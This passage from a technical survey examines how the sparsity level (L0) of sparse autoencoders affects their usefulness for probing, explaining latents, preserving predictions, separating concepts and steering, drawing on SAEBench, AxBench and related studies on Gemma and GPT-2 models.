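Word frequencies in English follow a similar law. For an SAE with 24,576 latents and an average L0 of 50, the most common latent would be active on 79% of tokens, the 100th on 5.8% and the 10,000th on 0.06%. In a batch of 1,536 tokens, the size Ayonrinde used, the 10,000th latent would be active on about one token. The method activates it even if its concept doesn't appear in the batch, so the method needs large batches.

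On GPT-2 Small, both designs preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at equal sparsity, and Feature Choice left no latents dead. But Ayonrinde sets the average number of active latents by hand, at 0.8% of the width. If that share applied at every width tested, L0 ran from about 25 in the narrowest SAE to about 200 in the widest. Ayonrinde gives no reason for the figure, and the designs only help allocate active latents well once someone has chosen their average number.

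The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues varies the number of latents in a different way, by letting them carry over from one token to the next. Each latent has a state h, which the SAE updates at every token from the latent's new value a:

new h = λ × old h + (1 − λ) × a

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns for each latent. The decoder uses the states instead of the new values. With λ = 0.9, a value of 10 adds 1 to the state, of which 0.9 remains at the next token, 0.81 at the one after, and so on. Only 20 latents per token get a new value on average, but many more have a state above zero. Luo and colleagues report that the number of latents with a state above zero settles at a small fraction of the dictionary. Even 1% of 16,384 latents would be 164, eight times the nominal k. When they allowed the decoder only 20 states per token, the error stayed within the range of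 ordinary SAEs. In designs like this, k is no longer the number of latents used to describe a token, so researchers have to count L0 from what the decoder receives.

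## How results on practical tests change with sparsity

A more practical way to choose L0 is to try SAEs on the tasks researchers want them for and see which values do best. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 with SAEs for GPT-2 Small that covered a range of widths and L0 values. They used four measures:

- downstream loss, or how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the activation;
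- probe loss, or how well latents detect concepts chosen in advance;
- explainability, or how well a simple pattern of tokens predicts when a latent is active;
- ablation sparsity, or how few of the model's output scores change when one latent becomes zero.

Wider SAEs generally did better on all four tests. A higher L0 improved probe loss and ablation sparsity, but it made latents harder to predict from token patterns. The best L0 also varied across later tests on larger models.

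### Detecting known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and encoded it with Gemma Scope SAEs. They picked the k latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then trained a linear classifier on those latents alone. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

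At any given width, SAEs with a larger L0 did better on average. Using more latents in the classifier also helped, while width made little difference. Average scores kept rising up to the largest L0 in the collection, so Kantamneni and colleagues used the SAEs with the largest L0 at widths of 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million for most of their later tests.

Even these SAEs did not beat ordinary probes, which are classifiers trained on the activation itself. For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues tried five ordinary methods and kept whichever did best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the options, this procedure selected one for 14 tasks, and the average score on unseen data fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no benefit on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, they did worse than logistic regression on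 the activation.

This is strong evidence against SAE probes as a general tool, because the set-up slightly favoured them. Kantamneni and colleagues chose which SAEs to use by their average scores on the test data. The result is also less surprising given that an SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks. The code can only help by making a concept easier to learn.

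Across eight tasks in which the texts changed after training, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression. The new texts were in another language, for example, or named cartoon characters instead of historical figures. This test used an SAE with an L0 of 114, chosen because its latents had published descriptions, so it doesn't show whether a denser SAE would have done better.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues used a stricter probing test on 35 tasks. The classifier is usually given only one latent, averaged over all the tokens in a text. Unless otherwise noted, the SAEs discussed here have about 65,000 latents and come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A moderate L0 was generally best, but the highest scores came from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. The scores fell within a narrow range, so the best L0 is uncertain. Every SAE scored well above the 0.65 achieved by a classifier given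 one number from the raw activation.

The number of latents in the classifier may explain why the two studies disagree about high L0. A classifier with 128 latents can detect a concept spread over several of them, so it benefits from any extra detail in the code, while a classifier with one latent benefits only if that latent matches the concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probing scores were highest at an L0 of around 200, which places their results between those of the two studies.

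The best L0 for probing also depends on how the SAE was trained. Bussmann and colleagues report that their Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries keep general latents active, are better at sparse probing than standard SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best probing scores in the usual range of L0, from about 40 to 200. Across the tests as a whole, their advantage often disappeared above 200, which is consistent with absorption causing much of the harm at low L0. A researcher who needs a sparse code for probing can therefore change the type of SAE instead of raising L0.

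### Explaining latents

SAEBench uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to test whether latents are easy to explain. The model writes a description of a latent based on texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 14 other sequences activate the latent. Two of these sequences are among the latent's strongest examples, two come from a sample that favours strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

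Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often improved this score, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for token patterns. A wider dictionary also generally improved it. This test supports a very sparse code more clearly than the others do.

However, the test gets harder as L0 rises. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, a latent of average frequency is active on 0.03% of tokens if L0 is 20 and on 1% if L0 is 640. If activations were independent and each sequence had 128 tokens, this latent would be active in 4% of random sequences at an L0 of 20 and in 72% at an L0 of 640. Real activations cluster in certain texts, so both figures are probably too high. At low L0, GPT-4o mini can label every random sequence inactive and rarely be wrong. At high L0, it also has to predict scattered and possibly weak activations, so an equally good description could get a lower score.

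The test is also poor at detecting absorption. If 1% of random sequences mention a bird but no other animal, the test's ten random sequences will include one less than 10% of the time. So the description "animals" will usually get a perfect score for the "generic animal" latent, even though that latent is inactive on birds. Since absorption is more common at low L0, a sparser SAE could score better on explanations while its general latents become less reliable.

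Latents that are active on a large share of tokens cause a different problem. Karvonen and colleagues mention uninterpretable high-frequency latents as a fault that researchers can miss if they only compare reconstruction at equal sparsity. A good explanation score is also weak evidence that such a latent has a clear meaning. If a latent is active on 10% of tokens, almost every 128-token sequence will activate it, so GPT-4o mini can answer "active" every time and almost always be right without understanding the latent.

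### Keeping the model's predictions

SAEBench measures how much of the language model's ability to predict text survives when the SAE's output replaces the activation:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means using the SAE's output does not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means the output is no better than zeros.

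The loss recovered score improved as L0 rose. Below an L0 of 100, the types of SAE differed clearly, with BatchTopK best and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most types did about equally well, so the choice of type matters much less there if prediction loss is the only concern.

Like reconstruction error, loss recovered can't be used to set an upper limit on L0. A baseline that Karvonen and colleagues built from principal components got the best possible score, even though nearly all of its components are active on every token.

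The score can also be high when the loss has increased a lot, because replacing an activation with zeros is so harmful. If H is 2.0, H₀ is 10.0 and H* is 2.4, loss recovered is 95%. But the loss has increased by 0.4, so the model typically gives the correct next token a third less probability. The increase in loss is more informative than the percentage for a researcher who wants to explain what the model does.

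### Whether low error keeps the right information

Even a small reconstruction error can remove the information a task needs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two SAEs with the same L0 and squared error can preserve different information. The example uses two activations, each with a value of 1 in a different dimension. One SAE reconstructs the first as 1.5 and the second exactly, and the other does the reverse. Both have one active latent per activation and a total squared error of 0.25, but each distorts a prediction that the other preserves.

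The predictions in this proof come from readouts, which are linear probes trained on the activations. For each task, Deshpande trains one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions, then compares their predictions. The probes are regularised, meaning that training penalises large weights. In a simplified case without sparsity, one can calculate the cost of leaving out a direction that has size σ² in the data:

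- cost in squared error: σ²
- cost in readouts: (σ² / (σ² + c))², where c is the strength of the regularisation

If c is 1, leaving out a direction of size 100 increases squared error by 100 and the average readout error by 0.98. For a direction of size 4, the increases are 4 and 0.64. The first direction therefore matters 25 times as much as the second for squared error, but only about 1.5 times as much for the average readout. An SAE trained on squared error alone may use its few active latents for large directions and leave out small ones that a probe could have used.

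Deshpande added the difference between the probes' predictions to the training loss and tested the new loss on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 31. In three pairs of training runs, the new loss reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6% to 11.4%. It also slightly reduced reconstruction error, and it did not make the SAEs less sparse.

The new SAEs did clearly better on 67% to 69% of a set of random prediction tasks, but in each pair of SAEs, the ordinary one preserved some tasks better. GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text were about as good on average with either kind, but the new SAEs did worse on a standard test of whether the model can work out which of two people a sentence refers to. In a test on a Pythia model, probes limited to a few latents did no better with the new SAEs; preserving information in the reconstruction is a different goal from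 concentrating it in a few latents.

These experiments show that the error at a given L0 is an unreliable guide to whether an SAE is accurate enough for a task. A researcher who needs a particular kind of information should check whether a probe can still find it in the reconstruction. If it can't, the researcher can try a higher L0 or a different training loss. The experiments hold L0 fixed, so they can't show which value is best.

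### Separating one concept from another

SAEBench has three tests of whether a researcher can change one concept without disturbing others. One of them, RAVEL, uses facts about cities and Nobel Prize winners. For example, the researcher replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and the model should then place Paris in Japan but still say Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

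Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several classes. The researcher zeroes the latents most relevant to one class, usually 20. With a good SAE, this makes that class's classifier much worse without affecting the others.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to use the wrong clue, such as a person's gender, to identify their profession. The researcher sets a few gender latents to zero and measures how much better the classifier identifies professions.

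| Test | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|
| RAVEL | Above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Above 400, with a stronger preference than RAVEL |
| Spurious correlation removal | Moderate |

Karvonen and colleagues had not expected the first two results, because most researchers use an L0 between 20 and 200. They suggest that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in one latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. This explanation is consistent with the toy experiments on mixing.

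The RAVEL result also has a simpler explanation. In the other two tests, Karvonen and colleagues typically add the SAE's original reconstruction error back after changing the latents, so that only the intended change affects the result. They skip this step in RAVEL because it lowered the scores. The model therefore has to work with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which puts SAEs with a low L0 at a disadvantage even if their latents separate concepts well. This can't explain the targeted probe perturbation result, so that result is better evidence that high sparsity makes concepts harder to separate.

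Adding the error back may help explain why spurious correlation removal favours a moderate L0. If L0 is too low, some of the information about gender is in the error, where setting latents to zero can't remove it. If L0 is too high, the information may be spread over more than 20 latents. But the same reasoning should apply to targeted probe perturbation, so the difference between the two tests remains unexplained.

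SAEBench also tests unlearning, where the researcher suppresses latents related to dangerous biology and checks that the model loses its knowledge of that subject but little other knowledge. This test is a weak guide to choosing L0, because Gemma 2 2B scored well enough on only one of the existing question sets for unlearning to be measured.

### Steering

Researchers can also use a latent to change what a model writes, by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made many researchers doubt that SAEs are good at this. The team took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and tried to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B include each concept in their answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall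 score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects the concepts in text. The table gives average scores over two layers of each model.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
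| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Wu and colleagues found that these SAE latents steered much worse than prompts or fine-tuning. They did not compare SAEs with different L0 values, so the claim that poor sparsity settings caused this result is a conjecture.

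Too low an L0 may explain some of the gap, because it makes an SAE mix features, and adding one latent's direction would then push the model towards several concepts at once. But most of the gap must have another cause. The difference between average activations, which doesn't use an SAE, scored only 0.239, so even if a better L0 brought SAEs up to that level, they would still be far behind LoRA.

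The automatic descriptions of latents also seem to lower detection scores. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 without any change to the SAEs, though it did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which often name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Other researchers have considered the opposite conjecture, that the L0 in *AxBench* was too high. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on three models, using five types of SAE and six L0 values. They compared the SAEs' explanation scores with their steering scores using Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

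| L0 | Agreement between explanation and steering scores (τ) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Only the first value is clearly different from chance. It means that in about 77% of pairs of SAEs at that L0, the SAE with better explanations also steered better. But each L0 has only 15 SAEs, five from each model, so some of the agreement could come from differences between the models. The figures also don't show which L0 steers best, because explanation and steering scores could agree closely at an L0 of 50 even if every SAE there steered badly.

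In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested the effect of L0 more directly. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to topics using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts. A latent matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of influence on the model's output, and chose a steering strength for each.

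Jørgensen and Hansen's main SAEs had 131,000 latents and were very sparse, with an L0 of about 10. On several of the websites, these SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompts. The scores changed little when they repeated the test with the denser versions that have published descriptions. L0 therefore seems to matter much less for steering than the choice of latents and labels.

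The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs, because the two methods had to produce different concepts. The Stack Exchange topics were probably easier, since prompts also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to get good steering from Llama Scope SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, so the result may not carry over to other models.

Their comparison may not cover the L0 values that matter most for the first conjecture. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE with published descriptions that had an L0 of 114. It also had 131,000 latents but came from another layer of Gemma 2 9B. If the denser SAEs in the steering test had a similar L0, both the sparser and denser sets were below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for Gemma 2 2B. A direct test would compare steering with SAEs whose L0 ranges from 10 to several hundred, using the same concepts and method of choosing latents.

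SAEs being compared need to have their latents chosen by the same method, because the method has such a large effect. Wang and colleagues selected latents by how much each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best group. After this selection, SAEs with better explanations no longer tended to gain more.

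### How the best L0 depends on the purpose

| Test | Source | Model | Width | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining latents | Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | Low |
| Probing with one latent | Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | Moderate, but above 200 for ReLU SAEs |
| Removing a spurious clue | Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | Moderate |
| Changing one concept alone | Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | Above 400 |
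| Keeping the model's predictions | Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | High |
| Probing with many latents | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 to 1 million | Highest available |
| Steering | Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | Little difference |

A low L0 helps people who want to read latents one at a time. A higher L0 is better for most other purposes, either because the code has to keep more information or because concepts have to stay separate. Tests that allow only a few latents per concept tend to give the best results at an intermediate L0.

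The SAEBench results are the most reliable for comparing L0 values, because Karvonen and colleagues kept the other conditions fixed. At each width, they trained all the SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Too little training is unlikely to explain the pattern, because many scores for SAEs with 16,000 latents had reached most of their final level after 50 million tokens. Wang and colleagues also held width fixed, while the other two studies used SAEs that Google DeepMind had already trained.

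Width also affected some results at equal L0. In SAEBench, wider SAEs generally had better explanations and kept more of the model's predictions, but most types became worse at removing spurious clues. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width had little effect on probing. The best L0 for one width may therefore not be the best for another, even on the same test.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise. They warn that combining the tests into a single score would require arbitrary weights, and choosing a compromise L0 requires them too. The explanation score is biased towards sparse codes, and without it the other tests would support a higher L0. The suggested range comes mainly from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, the tests based on labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns, possibly because such a small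 model represents those concepts less well.
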